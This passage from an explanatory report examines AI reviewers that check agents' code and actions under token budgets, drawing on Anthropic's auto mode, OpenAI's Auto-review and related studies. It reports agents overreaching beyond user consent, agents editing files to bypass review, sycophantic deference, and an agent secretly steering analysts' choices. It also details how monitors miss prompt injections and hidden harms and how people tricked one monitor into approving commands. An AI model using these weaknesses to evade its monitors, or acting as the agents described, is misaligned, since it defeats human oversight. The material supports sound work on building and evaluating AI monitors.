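In December 2025 they reported a test of this on OpenAI's own code. They took problems that an earlier AI reviewer had flagged and people had confirmed, then measured how many a newer reviewer, GPT-5.1-Codex, found with different inference budgets. The newer reviewer found a large share of the serious problems even with a small fraction of the tokens used by the model that wrote the code. Larger budgets mostly reduced false alarms.

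As the budget shrank, though, the reviewer's ability to catch known problems fell more for Codex's code than for people's code. A team that sets its review budget by testing on human code could therefore miss more problems than it expects once an agent writes the code. Trębacz and colleagues suggest that AI-written code may be harder to check. The reviewer and Codex are also the same underlying model with different tasks, so they may miss the same problems. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

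The test probably also overstates how well the reviewer performs. It includes only problems that an AI reviewer had already found once, so it leaves out faults that are hard for any such model to notice. When a larger budget led to a new finding, the researchers needed a person to check whether it was correct.

In ordinary use, the reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex. Authors changed the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on people's pull requests. Trębacz and colleagues take the similar figures as a sign that the reviewer still works on AI-written code. But these figures only measure the quality of the comments the reviewer made, and a reviewer could score just as well while missing many more faults.

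### When checking costs more than trying again

If checking an answer takes as much computation as producing one, it may be better to produce more answers instead. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (Singhi, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of using a fixed amount of computation on mathematics and science problems. In *majority voting*, a model solves the problem many times and submits the most common answer. In the alternative, the model produces fewer solutions, checks each several times by writing out an assessment, and submits the one with the best average score.

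If the model produces $S$ solutions and checks each one $V$ times, the total cost is proportional to

$$C = S(1+\lambda V),$$

where $\lambda$ is the length of a check divided by the length of a solution, both in tokens. This is the cost ratio for a single check. For the verifiers that Singhi and colleagues trained specially, $\lambda$ was 2, because an assessment goes through the solution step by step and ends up longer than the solution itself. With 32 checks, each solution costs $1 + 2\times 32 = 65$ units. Four solutions with all their checks cost 260 units, which would pay for 260 solutions and a vote.

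Earlier work had compared the methods at the same number of solutions, which left out the cost of checking. On that basis checking looked four times as efficient as voting. With the cost included, checking needed 8 times as much computation just to match voting in the main experiment. The figure varied with the model and the test:

| Model and test | Computation to match voting's best result | Computation for a larger gain | Size of that gain |
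|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | 8 times | 128 times | 3.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AIME 2024 | 16 times | 256 times | almost double |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, MATH | 64 times | 512 times | 5.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MATH | 4 times | 64 times | 1.7% |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | 4 times | 16 times | 2.5% |

Voting stops improving the score at around 128 solutions, and beyond that only checking can raise it. Checking helped most on hard problems, where the right answer may be too rare among the attempts to win a vote. With ten times the computation, the best results came from generating about 3.7 times as many solutions and checking each one about 2.5 times as often.

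These results don't mean that voting can replace review. Voting requires answers that a program can compare, such as numbers, and 260 versions of a pull request will all be different. It also selects any mistake that most attempts share. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, reports that when Llama-3-8B tried each of 128 mathematics problems thousands of times, it found the right answer at least once for 98% of them. Majority voting chose the right answer for only about 43%.

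Repeated checks by AI reviewers can fail in the same way. Iyengar used existing data in which eight AI judges assessed 100 answers to each problem. On a set of competition mathematics problems, 50.7% of the wrong answers passed a single judgement, and 53.4% passed a majority vote of nine judgements. A third of the wrong answers got past at least six of the eight judges, so additional judgements mostly repeated the mistake. On graduate-level science questions, where the judges' errors overlapped less, using nine judgements instead of one improved the final results by up to 4.8 percentage points.

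A weak check also limits what a proposer can achieve by trying until something passes. If a share $p$ of its attempts is right, the miss rate is $m$ and the false alarm rate is $a$, the chance that an accepted attempt is right is

$$\frac{(1-a)\,p}{(1-a)\,p + m\,(1-p)},$$

however many attempts it makes. With one attempt in five right, a miss rate of 20% and a false alarm rate of 5%, this comes to 54%. More attempts make it likelier that something gets through the gate, but they don't make it likelier that the accepted proposal is right.

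### Better proposers make errors that are harder to find

The miss rate also depends on which model made the mistake. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models solve more than 4,000 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning, then had each model judge all 15 models' solutions, including its own. To keep the comparison fair, they measured miss rates only on problems that every model had got wrong at least once.

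In mathematics, one reviewer, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from the fairly weak Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The pattern was similar in all three subjects and for nearly every reviewer.

Zhou and colleagues examined about 99,000 wrong solutions to find the reason. Weak models often contradict themselves, make basic arithmetic mistakes or fail to give an answer, all of which are easy to notice. Strong models are more likely to overlook a case early and then reason correctly from there, so the rest of the solution looks sound.

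If reviewers miss a larger share of a stronger model's errors, this can cancel the benefit of using it. Suppose a weak model gets half of its solutions wrong and the reviewer misses 32% of those. The reviewer then accepts 16 wrong solutions out of every 100 proposed. If a stronger model gets only 20% wrong but the reviewer misses 83% of those, the reviewer accepts almost 17.

A stronger reviewer didn't solve the problem. When the proposers were strong, GPT-4o improved the results only slightly more than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B did. Two reviewers that reasoned at length before deciding showed a milder form of the same pattern.

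AI reviewers often check a solution by solving the problem themselves and comparing answers. Checking then takes about as much work as proposing, and the check is only as good as the reviewer's own solution. Mistakes in that solution caused false alarms on hard problems. In 39% of the cases where the reviewer rejected a correct solution, its own reference answer contained a mistake.

All of these models are old. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and much stronger models now both write and review. Evidence from 2026 supports part of the finding. Iyengar compared 17 models on a standard coding benchmark and measured what share of their wrong programs still passed a fixed set of tests. That share rose from 1.5% for the weak Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o, almost perfectly in line with the models' ability. This repeats an earlier result by Stroebl and colleagues, and it matters for anyone who relies on an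 existing test suite to screen an agent's code. But Iyengar reused public data, so these models are no newer than those Zhou and colleagues studied.

Iyengar also found that the effect can disappear for AI reviewers that score each answer and accept those above a threshold. With a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 such reviewers accepted more wrong answers from a larger Llama model than from a smaller one. When Iyengar reset the threshold for each model so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 did. The larger model's answers had received higher scores whether they were right or wrong. In signal detection terms, the reviewers had become more lenient but no worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Leniency may also explain some of what Zhou and colleagues saw, since their reviewers accepted more of the strong models' correct answers too, but those reviewers gave only yes-or-no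 verdicts, so there is no threshold to adjust. With either kind of reviewer, a team should measure the miss rate again whenever it changes the proposer.

More recent models do review better. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) tested two leading models and four smaller open ones on Olympiad-level proofs that human experts had graded. Each model's score was the average of the share of correct proofs it accepted and the share of flawed proofs it rejected. Scores ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The smaller models scored lower almost entirely because they missed more errors. They would repeat a flawed step and approve it, or supply a missing argument themselves and give the proof credit for it.

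Better instructions closed much of that gap. Naik and colleagues ran each small model 12 times on a proof with eight different sets of instructions, such as checking each use of a theorem, and accepted the proof if at least eight runs approved it. Qwen3.5-35B then performed about as well as the leading models. One of the most useful instructions during the search was to repair the proof and reject it if the repair was substantial, which used the model's tendency to fill gaps as a test of the proof. However, the instructions have to suit the model. A strict step-by-step version made every model reject many correct proofs.

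A cheaper model can therefore review mathematics nearly as well as an expensive one, but it needs 12 runs per proof. The experiment doesn't show whether errors from stronger provers are harder to catch, because it compared reviewers, not proposers. Repeating Zhou and colleagues' comparison using the leading models of 2026 would test this.

### Research plans and other proposals without a certificate

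Many proposals, unlike mathematics problems, have no right answer that someone can eventually establish, so reviewers have to rely on judgement. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measures how well AI models can judge plans for AI safety research. The benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals, and the model has to pick the one in each pair that an experienced researcher preferred.

The pairs come from 135 proposals that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote in answer to 45 questions. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in the field rated the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them rated the proposals for each question, first alone and then again after discussing their disagreements with a partner. The ratings took about 90 hours of researchers' time, or 40 minutes per proposal, so checking was time-consuming even though nobody tested whether any of the plans would work.

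The ratings were also unreliable at first. Before discussion, two researchers preferred the same proposal in a pair 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. Some disagreements were about whether a method would work, and others came from misreading the text. After discussion, agreement rose to 68% among raters who felt strongly confident. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs whose overall scores differed by at least two points, and they estimate 77% human agreement on those pairs.

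The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time. The other leading models scored between about 41% and the high fifties, and guessing would give 50%. With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten points, so the ranking of the models is not reliable. The gap between most of the models and the researchers is still fairly clear.

More computation helped less than it does in mathematics. Fable 5 improved from 48% at its lowest reasoning effort to 60% at the highest, but no other model improved consistently. Reversing the order of the two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the original question, which the researchers had been told not to focus on. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on pairs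 that shared a question, but there were only 18 such pairs.

The 77% measures agreement between researchers, who could all be wrong about which plan is better. A commenter on the online forum LessWrong objected that neither the people nor the models in *TASTE* had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The benchmark is probably better evidence about quick screening than about thorough review, but quick screening is what an overloaded reviewer would most like to hand over to a model.

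Newer models haven't closed the gap. Sarah Wang reran the benchmark in November 2026 and reported the results in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* Two other new models scored close to chance. With so few pairs, a model could easily score several points below 50% by guessing, so the low score doesn't prove that GPT-6.2 Astra prefers bad proposals. It does suggest that general progress has not given models this kind of judgement, even though models of the same generation can prove theorems that had been open for decades.

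A reviewer who can't judge a plan by reading it could approve a small, reversible part and look at the outcome before deciding on the rest. The trial takes time and resources on top of the review, and it doesn't help if the plan's first step is irreversible or its results take years to appear.

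## Using AI reviewers on a limited compute budget

In the running example, a full AI review takes 50,000 tokens, so the daily budget of 12 million tokens covers only 240 of the 1,000 proposals. An AI reviewer can still look at all of them if most get a check that uses fewer tokens. A common arrangement is to run a quick check on every proposal and a careful one only on those that the quick check flags.

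### A quick check before a careful one

If the quick check costs $c_1$ tokens, the careful check costs $c_2$, and the quick check flags a share $f$ of proposals, the average cost per proposal is

$$c_1 + f\,c_2.$$

Suppose the quick check takes 5,000 tokens and flags 9% of proposals. Review then takes an average of 9,500 tokens per proposal, or 9.5 million a day, and the load ratio falls from 4.2 to 0.8. The team stays within budget as long as the quick check flags fewer than 14% of proposals.

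Much of the compute saving comes from having the model write less. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) ran three AI reviewers on the same 1,215 cases. One typically wrote two tokens per case, while the other two reasoned first and typically wrote 2,733 and 823. The two-token reviewer judged both cases correctly in only 4 of 24 linked pairs, compared with 23 and 20 for the others. A two-token verdict is clearly a poor final decision, although the three reviewers were different models, so the reasoning may not explain the whole gap.

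The order of the checks also determines which errors they can correct. Let $m_1$ and $a_1$ be the quick check's miss rate and false alarm rate, and let $m_2$ and $a_2$ be the careful check's rates on the proposals it receives. The system blocks a proposal only if both checks object, so

$$\text{miss rate} = m_1 + (1-m_1)\,m_2, \qquad \text{false alarm rate} = a_1 a_2.$$

The careful check runs only on what the quick check flags. It can remove false alarms, but it can also wrongly clear real faults, and it can't catch faults that the quick check missed. Designers therefore tune the quick check to flag too much.

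### Auto mode step by step

Anthropic's automatic mode for Claude Code, called auto mode, puts two free steps in front of its two checks:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, run immediately. So do actions that match a narrow rule the user has written. Auto mode suspends broad rules, such as one that allows every Python command, because they would let the riskiest commands skip review.
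2. Edits to files inside the project also run without review, since the user can inspect them later through version control.
3. Everything else, including most shell commands and web requests, goes to a quick filter. Its instructions tell the model to err on the side of blocking and to answer with a single token.
4. If the filter objects, the model gets the same text again with a new final instruction to reason carefully, and this second answer decides.

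Because only the last instruction changes, the system can reuse nearly all the computation it spent on reading the text the first time.

Anthropic measured the filter alone and then both checks together:

| Test | Filter alone | Filter, then reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses on 52 real overreaching actions | 6.6% | 17% |
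| Misses on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The reasoning step cleared about 95% of the false alarms. It also released about 11% of the overreaching actions that the filter had caught.

The 17% miss rate comes from nine misses in 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged afterwards, so it leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed.

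In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not asked for a force push, which overwrites the history of a shared branch. Anthropic tried to correct this by changing the instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

Anthropic has since changed the system. According to its *Choose a permission mode*, the default model is now Claude Sonnet 5 instead of Sonnet 4.6, and a user's approval lifts a block only if it names the detail that makes the action dangerous, such as the branch to overwrite. The software also checks for unsaved work before a command that could discard it and reports the result to the reviewer.

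Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the reviewer with synthetic attacks before and after Anthropic gave it more context of this kind. Anthropic reports that the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic hadn't seen, the improved reviewer caught about half of those the earlier version had missed and missed about 2% of those it had caught. The synthetic attacks were deliberately harder than ordinary mistakes, so the 7% doesn't replace the 17%.

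### What these rates would mean for 1,000 proposals a day

Applying auto mode's rates to the running example gives a rough idea of the daily workload. The figures are only illustrative, because Anthropic measured the rates on agents' actions, and the rates may differ for code changes or plans.

| Per day | Filter alone | Filter, then reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty proposals flagged, out of 10 | 9.3 | 8.3 |
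| Faulty proposals missed | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| Acceptable proposals flagged, out of 990 | 84 | 4 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 10% | 68% |

With both checks, people would receive about 12 flags a day. Reviewing them at 15 minutes each would take three of the team's 60 hours. Because the 17% is uncertain, the number of missed faults could range from about one to three a day.

With the filter alone, people would receive about 93 flags, which would take 23 hours to check. The team has that much time, so it could skip the reasoning step and catch one more fault a day. But nine of every ten flags would be wrong, and people who see mostly false alarms may start to dismiss the real ones.

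### When a flag is worth a person's time

Trębacz and colleagues give a rule for this choice in their work on OpenAI's code reviewer. Let $p$ be the probability that a flag is correct, $S$ the cost that a correct flag saves, $V$ the cost of having a person check it, and $F$ the further damage from a false alarm, such as lost trust in the reviewer. A flag is worth showing if

$$p\,S - V - (1-p)\,F > 0, \qquad\text{or}\qquad p > \frac{V+F}{S+F}.$$

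In the running example, a missed fault takes five hours to repair, so $S$ is 300 minutes. Checking a flag takes 15 minutes, and suppose a false alarm does another 10 minutes' worth of damage. A flag is then worth showing if it has more than an 8% chance of being correct. The filter's flags are correct 10% of the time, so they barely qualify, with an average gain of 6 minutes each. After the reasoning step, the average gain is about 185 minutes per flag.

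A comment about a typo isn't worth showing, even if it is certainly correct, when it would save five minutes but take longer than that to check. Trębacz and colleagues give a similar example of a spelling mistake in a personal research notebook.

The rule also shows when the reasoning step does more harm than good. The step spares people about 81 flags a day, which saves roughly 2,000 minutes of checking and false-alarm damage, but it lets through one more fault. If that fault would do more damage than about 32 hours of lost work, the team should have people check everything the filter flags. A deleted production database could easily do that much damage, but most bugs wouldn't. This assumes that people recognise every real fault among the flags. The harm from each false alarm also probably rises as false alarms become more common.

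OpenAI lets teams use written instructions to set how much its AI reviewer reports, from only the most certain and critical problems to as many findings as possible. During training, OpenAI uses more sensitive checks because false alarms there don't take up a developer's time.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI saves most of the computation by using a sandbox. Only 7.2% of actions in its snapshot needed approval, and GPT-5.4 Thinking checked each of those once, carefully, at a low reasoning setting. Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review approved 99.1% of requests in a sample of real use, which largely explains the roughly 200-fold drop in stops for human approval.

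Auto-review's false alarm rate may be lower than the remaining 0.9%. The researchers compared its decisions with requests that users had approved, and users approve many requests without reading them, so some of its refusals may have been correct.

OpenAI measured misses using synthetic cases. Auto-review refused 90.3% of those in which the agent overreached, for example by weakening security or doing something irreversible. It refused 99.3% of the actions caused by prompt injection in three categories of attack. When OpenAI added destructive deletions and data tampering, the rate fell to 90.2%, which the researchers attribute mainly to cases that weren't serious enough to refuse.

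OpenAI's miss rate of 9.7% on overreach and Anthropic's 17% aren't directly comparable because the companies used different cases. Anthropic's reviewer missed far fewer synthetic leaks than real overreaching actions, so synthetic tests may be easier.

The reviewers also work from different information. OpenAI's reviewer sees the agent's messages to the user and the results of its earlier commands, and it can look up missing facts, though it rarely does. Anthropic's reviewer sees neither the messages nor the results, and it became worse at catching overreach when Anthropic included both. Showing it only the agent's actions, without the user's requests, produced the fewest misses but blocked actions users had plainly asked for. OpenAI's reviewer has more evidence, but it also reads more text that could mislead it.

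Anthropic commissioned one direct comparison from Trajectory Labs, which tested 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Most of this difference comes from the models rather than the reviewers. Without a reviewer, attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time against the Claude models and 19.03% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's reviewer therefore stopped about two-thirds of the attacks that would have succeeded. Anthropic's reviewer had almost none to stop, so the test gives less evidence that it works. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

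### What the text of a command leaves out

Independent tests of auto mode have been less favourable than Anthropic's. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) used tasks in which the user's goal was clear but the permitted scope was not, and found a miss rate well above 17%. Part of the reason was the rule that lets edits inside the project skip review. When the expected command-line tool was missing, agents often changed files directly. There were 93 such changes, 36.8% of all the actions that altered anything. The tasks were deliberately ambiguous, so the overall miss rate doesn't describe ordinary use, but edits inside the project skip review in ordinary use too.

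A reviewer that reads only the command can also miss what the command will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a build command that removes temporary files in one project but deletes the source code in another, because the two projects define different scripts for it to run.

Their alternative, Caper, first runs the command in an isolated copy of the workspace with no network access. It then gives the AI reviewer a short report of the effects, such as which files changed. If the reviewer approves, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise, it restores the earlier state and sends the agent the reason for the rejection.

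Wu, Chen and colleagues compared Caper with auto mode inside Claude Code, using the same agent and reviewer models for both. On 682 tasks with various dangers, harm occurred in 14.8% with auto mode and 10.0% with Caper. On 102 tasks where the danger was hidden inside a tool, harm occurred in 62.7% with auto mode and 6.9% with Caper. The reviewer model came from OpenAI, so the test is better evidence about auto mode's design than about the product Anthropic ships.

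A further experiment, outside Claude Code, tested whether more reasoning could replace this evidence. When the model predicted a command's effects from the files involved, harm fell to 3.9%, but the reviewer also blocked 61.8% of harmless versions of the tasks. When it saw the actual effects, harm was 7.8% and it blocked only 1.0% of the harmless versions. Providing the evidence raised the cost per task from 1.7 to 1.9 cents. The typical report was under a kilobyte, compared with about 62 kilobytes for the raw log.

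A trial run works only for effects that the system can contain and undo, so it can't show what a remote server would do with a request. Neither set of tasks included an attacker who knew about the trial run. But for local commands, a reviewer with a small budget may learn more from a short record of what happened in the trial run than from thousands of tokens of speculation.

### Reviewers that make the same mistakes

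Auto mode's reasoning step can't catch what the filter missed, so a team that wants fewer misses needs a second reviewer that can block proposals the first one passed. This takes more compute because the second reviewer has to examine everything. If each reviewer misses 17% of faults and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss 2.9% of faults. If the second misses half of the faults that the first misses, both will miss 8.5%.

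The 60% figure that Reid and colleagues cite for shared wrong answers comes from Kim and colleagues' *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). The study also found that when two models are both wrong, they are more likely to give the same wrong answer if they come from the same developer or share a base architecture. The same is true of more accurate models, so replacing both reviewers with more accurate ones may make them less independent.

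AI coding products often review their own pull requests. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) identified 248,641 agent-written pull requests with at least one AI review. Among these, Copilot had reviewed 95.7% of its own pull requests, Devin 76.5%, Codex 54.1%, and Claude Code only 0.5%. Some products offer several models, so the writer and reviewer may be different models even when the product is the same.

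Models are also lenient towards their own work. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that models rated actions as safer and more correct when they attributed those actions to themselves. In one setting, this bias made a model five times as likely to approve a code change that followed a prompt injection. The bias was strongest when a model judged something it had just produced. Auto mode and Auto-review both use a separate model call for review, which should reduce the bias but doesn't give the reviewer different knowledge.

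Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested whether a different model finds different faults. Claude wrote the test material, 30 pieces of code, tutorials and talk scripts, which contained 150 planted errors. Two fresh reviews by Claude together found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. Findings overlapped by 52 to 62% between two sessions with the same model and by 37 to 46% between different models.

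The gain may have come partly from GPT-5.4's strength. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 found nearly as many errors as the mixed pair, and the difference could have been due to chance. A cheap third model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better as a reviewer than Claude reviewing its own work. Song's study is small, has a single author, and used a program to match findings to errors. It supports adding a strong reviewer from another developer more than adding a weak one for variety.

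### When a weaker reviewer defers

To save money, a team may choose a reviewer that is smaller than the proposer or reasons less. Such a reviewer may agree with a proposal because it can't work out whether the proposal is right.

In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on logic puzzles. The models answered with their reasoning switched off, and then a scripted user insisted on a wrong answer three times. On the hardest puzzles, the models gave in 35.5% of the time when they couldn't solve the puzzle and 3.5% of the time when they could. When two of the models repeated the test at maximum reasoning, their rates of giving in on hard puzzles fell from 19.2% and 12.5% to zero.

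The pressure in that experiment came from a user, but models also yield to other AI systems. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), models facing a unanimous group of other agents went along with it 13.3% of the time, and asking them to reason step by step cut this to 6.7%. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) found that a small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, corrected a wrong group answer 3.6% of the time, while the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash did so 34.4% of the time.

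Giving the reviewer a grander title probably won't stop it from deferring to a more capable model. In *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), GPT-3.5-turbo kept deferring to the more capable GPT-4.1-nano even after the researchers assigned it high status. Deferring can be reasonable when the other model is usually right, as it is for the superior in Aghion and Tirole's model of authority, but a reviewer that defers adds no protection.

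The experiments used mostly small or older models, and none involved approving an agent's actions. Still, they suggest that cutting a reviewer's reasoning does the most damage when proposals are hard to judge. Anthropic's one-token filter partly avoids this problem because it is instructed to block when in doubt and is never shown the agent's arguments.

### When the token budget runs out

A reviewer can run out of tokens or time before reaching a decision, so the system needs a rule for when that happens. Claude Code denies an action if Anthropic's server returns no verdict, and it can stop the agent's turn after ten such responses in a row. OpenAI reports a timeout separately from a refusal and tells the agent that a timeout doesn't prove the action unsafe. This distinction also keeps the records accurate, which matters because a rise in timeouts calls for more capacity rather than a change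 of policy.

In the running example, the team could reserve 5 million tokens each day for the quick filter, which leaves enough for 140 careful checks. If the filter flags 200 proposals on a busy day, 60 of them can wait until the next day or go to people, who can review up to 240. The filter still covers every proposal, and a shortage delays flagged work instead of letting faults through. Giving all 200 a shorter careful check would avoid the delay, but the evidence on deference suggests that review quality would drop most on the hardest proposals. AI reviewers also lose accuracy on long inputs, so a larger token budget wouldn't fully solve the problem.

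A team can often save compute by sending fewer actions to the reviewer. OpenAI advises that if too many routine actions reach the reviewer, the team should adjust the sandbox rather than teach the reviewer to approve them. It recommends narrow permissions, such as one for a project's usual test command, over a general permission to run Python. Both companies also limit repeated refusals, which keeps an agent from using up the review budget on repeated attempts. OpenAI interrupts the agent after three refusals in a row, or after ten within the last 50 reviews.

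### Trusting a clean review too much

Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could treat a clean automated review as a guarantee. In the running example, a proposal that passes both checks still has about a 0.17% chance of being faulty, down from 1%. Roughly 988 proposals pass every day, and nearly two of them are faulty.

Whether relying on the AI reviewer makes a team less safe depends on how carefully people were reviewing before. The paid testers in Anthropic's experiment refused so few of the planted commands that relying on the reviewer instead would lose little human scrutiny. A team whose members caught 90% of faults by reading carefully would do worse if they stopped reading and relied on a reviewer that catches 83%.

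Experts may also not notice how much an AI system influences them. *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, a Romanian news report from Mediafax, describes an Anthropic experiment in which 50 analysts worked with an agent that secretly favoured one of two reasonable methods at each of four decisions. The analysts chose the favoured method 86% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the agent had no influence. Yet 52% of those who answered a final questionnaire thought their recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the agent's. The analysts weren't overlooking errors, since both methods were defensible, and nobody has yet run the same kind of test with an AI reviewer's approvals.

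Both companies state the limits of their products. Anthropic's documentation says that auto mode "does not guarantee safety". Trębacz and colleagues say that people and automated systems testing Auto-review found ways to trick it into approving commands. They are fixing these cases but don't expect this kind of reviewer ever to offer firm guarantees. They also warn against relying on it to stop a model deliberately hiding its intentions, because the reviewer judges only the requests that reach it and a harmful request can look harmless.

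## How long material weakens an AI reviewer

A larger token budget lets an AI reviewer read more, but the reviewer may use some of that text poorly. The record of a long coding session can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. Several leading models accept a million tokens at once, roughly 750,000 words, so the whole record often fits. But leading models used as monitors in 2026 missed more in very long transcripts than in short ones.

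### Why some of the input counts for less

Language models draw on earlier text through a mechanism called attention, which gives every earlier token a weight at each step. The weights add up to 1, so more attention for one token means less for the others, as Nikolay Savinov of Google DeepMind explains, quoted in The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro beats OpenAI's o3 model*.

A simplified case shows how quickly the weight can shrink. The model gives each token a relevance score and turns the scores into weights with an exponential formula. Suppose one token in a dangerous command scores 10 points higher than $n$ other tokens, which all have the same score. Its weight is

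$$w = \frac{e^{10}}{e^{10}+n}.$$

That comes to 69% among 10,000 other tokens, 18% among 100,000 and 2% among a million. Real models run many such steps and can learn to score relevant text further above the rest, so training can offset much of the dilution.

Training may also contribute. *Intelligence Degradation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) argues that models adapt mainly to short and medium texts. The open Qwen models in its tests performed much worse once the text passed a certain length, even when all of it was relevant.

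In 2024 Liu and colleagues found that models used information in the middle of a long input less than information at either end, an effect known as "lost in the middle". *The Root Theorem of Context Engineering* (2026) distinguishes this from a general decline as the context window fills, which it estimates at 1 to 2% per 100,000 tokens. That estimate comes from the paper's own working sessions and has no independent confirmation.

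### Advertised and effective length

A model's *effective context length* is the longest input on which it still performs a given task to a stated standard. It can be far shorter than the advertised length. One common test hides eight pieces of information in a long text and asks the model to retrieve them. Buntz (2026), in *Claude Opus 4.6 targets research workflows with 1M-token context window*, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* give these scores:

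| Model | Shorter input | Up to a million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | 18.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% (128,000 tokens) | 26.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 76% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% (256,000 to 512,000) | 73.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% (256,000 to 512,000) | 96.3% |

OpenAI's figures in the last column cover inputs from 512,000 to a million tokens, while the other companies' figures are for a full million, so they are only roughly comparable. Even so, the best models of late 2026 have nearly closed a gap that was very wide at the start of the year.

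Retrieval tests specify what to find, whereas a reviewer has to notice problems that nobody has described and may have to connect several steps to see them. The GraphWalks test fills the input with links between points in a network. One task, finding every point that links directly to a given one, is close to a lookup. Another, finding the points a set number of steps away, requires following chains of links. Agentpedia, summarising Anthropic's system card from June 2026, reports that Claude Mythos 5 scored 97.5 out of 100 on the first task at a million tokens. On the second, it scored 91.1 at 256,000 tokens but only 79.4 at a million.

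A model can also fail well before its context window is full if the task is hard enough. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026), several leading models did well on texts of 128,000 tokens, but their scores collapsed when the questions became harder. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) varied how many steps of deduction a question required. Claude Opus 4.7 did well up to 12 steps but was close to guessing at 22, although the inputs were well within its advertised context length. The inputs also grew with the number of steps, so the test can't fully separate the effect of harder reasoning from that of longer input.

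Some evidence suggests that length alone does little harm. *GraphNIAH* (2026) tested reasoning about real networks at 200,000, 500,000 and 922,000 tokens. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 38% and 44% at all three lengths, but it was already failing most questions at the shortest, so its steady score doesn't mean that it could review long material well. Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 71% to 60%, a drop that was not statistically significant.

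Long material weakens some models much more than others. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. The median loss at the longer length was 10.4 percentage points, but three Llama models lost more than 25 and one model lost nothing. Most models also invented more answers about things that weren't in the documents. A reviewer that did this could approve a command based on a permission the user never gave.

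*The Oversight Gap* (Xu, September 2026) reported the same kind of variation among AI monitors. Seven models had to decide whether a service had leaked one customer's data to another, given two runs of the same session and a rule for comparing them. The sessions ranged from 2 to 64 turns. Five models did as well or better on the longest sessions. The other two lost up to 39 points, going from nearly perfect to barely better than chance, and their scores on short sessions did not predict the drop. The average across all seven declined smoothly, although no individual model followed that pattern.

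The models Xu tested were old, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and the sessions were synthetic. Newer models may stay reliable over longer sessions, but a team can't establish that from a short test. It needs to measure the miss rate at the session lengths its reviewer will handle, and measure it again when it changes the model.

### How this differs from human fatigue

Reviewing proposals all day affects how a person reviews the later ones. A model's parameters don't change between calls, so if each call starts with an empty context, the model reviews the thousandth proposal the same way as the first. The paid testers did worse late in a session, but Anthropic's classifier did not, probably in part because it reads a short input.

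A tired person does worst late in a session, but a model may use the end of a long input better than the middle. Its performance also recovers as soon as the software clears its context.

Within a single context, though, earlier items can affect later ones. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, asked five small open models to judge 2,000 items, first one at a time and then in random batches of 25. One model marked a student's answer correct when judging it alone and in one batch, but partly correct in two other batches.

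Putting the same items into different batches changed 11 to 22% of decisions about harmful comments and student answers. Trivial edits to the prompt, such as renaming the items, changed at most 8.4%. Four larger models changed 6 to 15% of their decisions. On the much easier task of deciding whether a review's rating was four stars or more, a new batch changed only 3 to 4% of decisions.

To find the cause, the researchers also edited a model's answers partway through. Changing the other items' texts affected the next verdict, and so did changing only the verdicts the model had already written. The first item in a batch, which has no verdicts before it, was less sensitive to reordering than the others. This looks more like judging each item against the last few than like fatigue. People make similar errors. Xie and Alanwar cite research showing that people rate things relative to the range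 they have seen and avoid long runs of the same decision.

### Is batching accurate enough?

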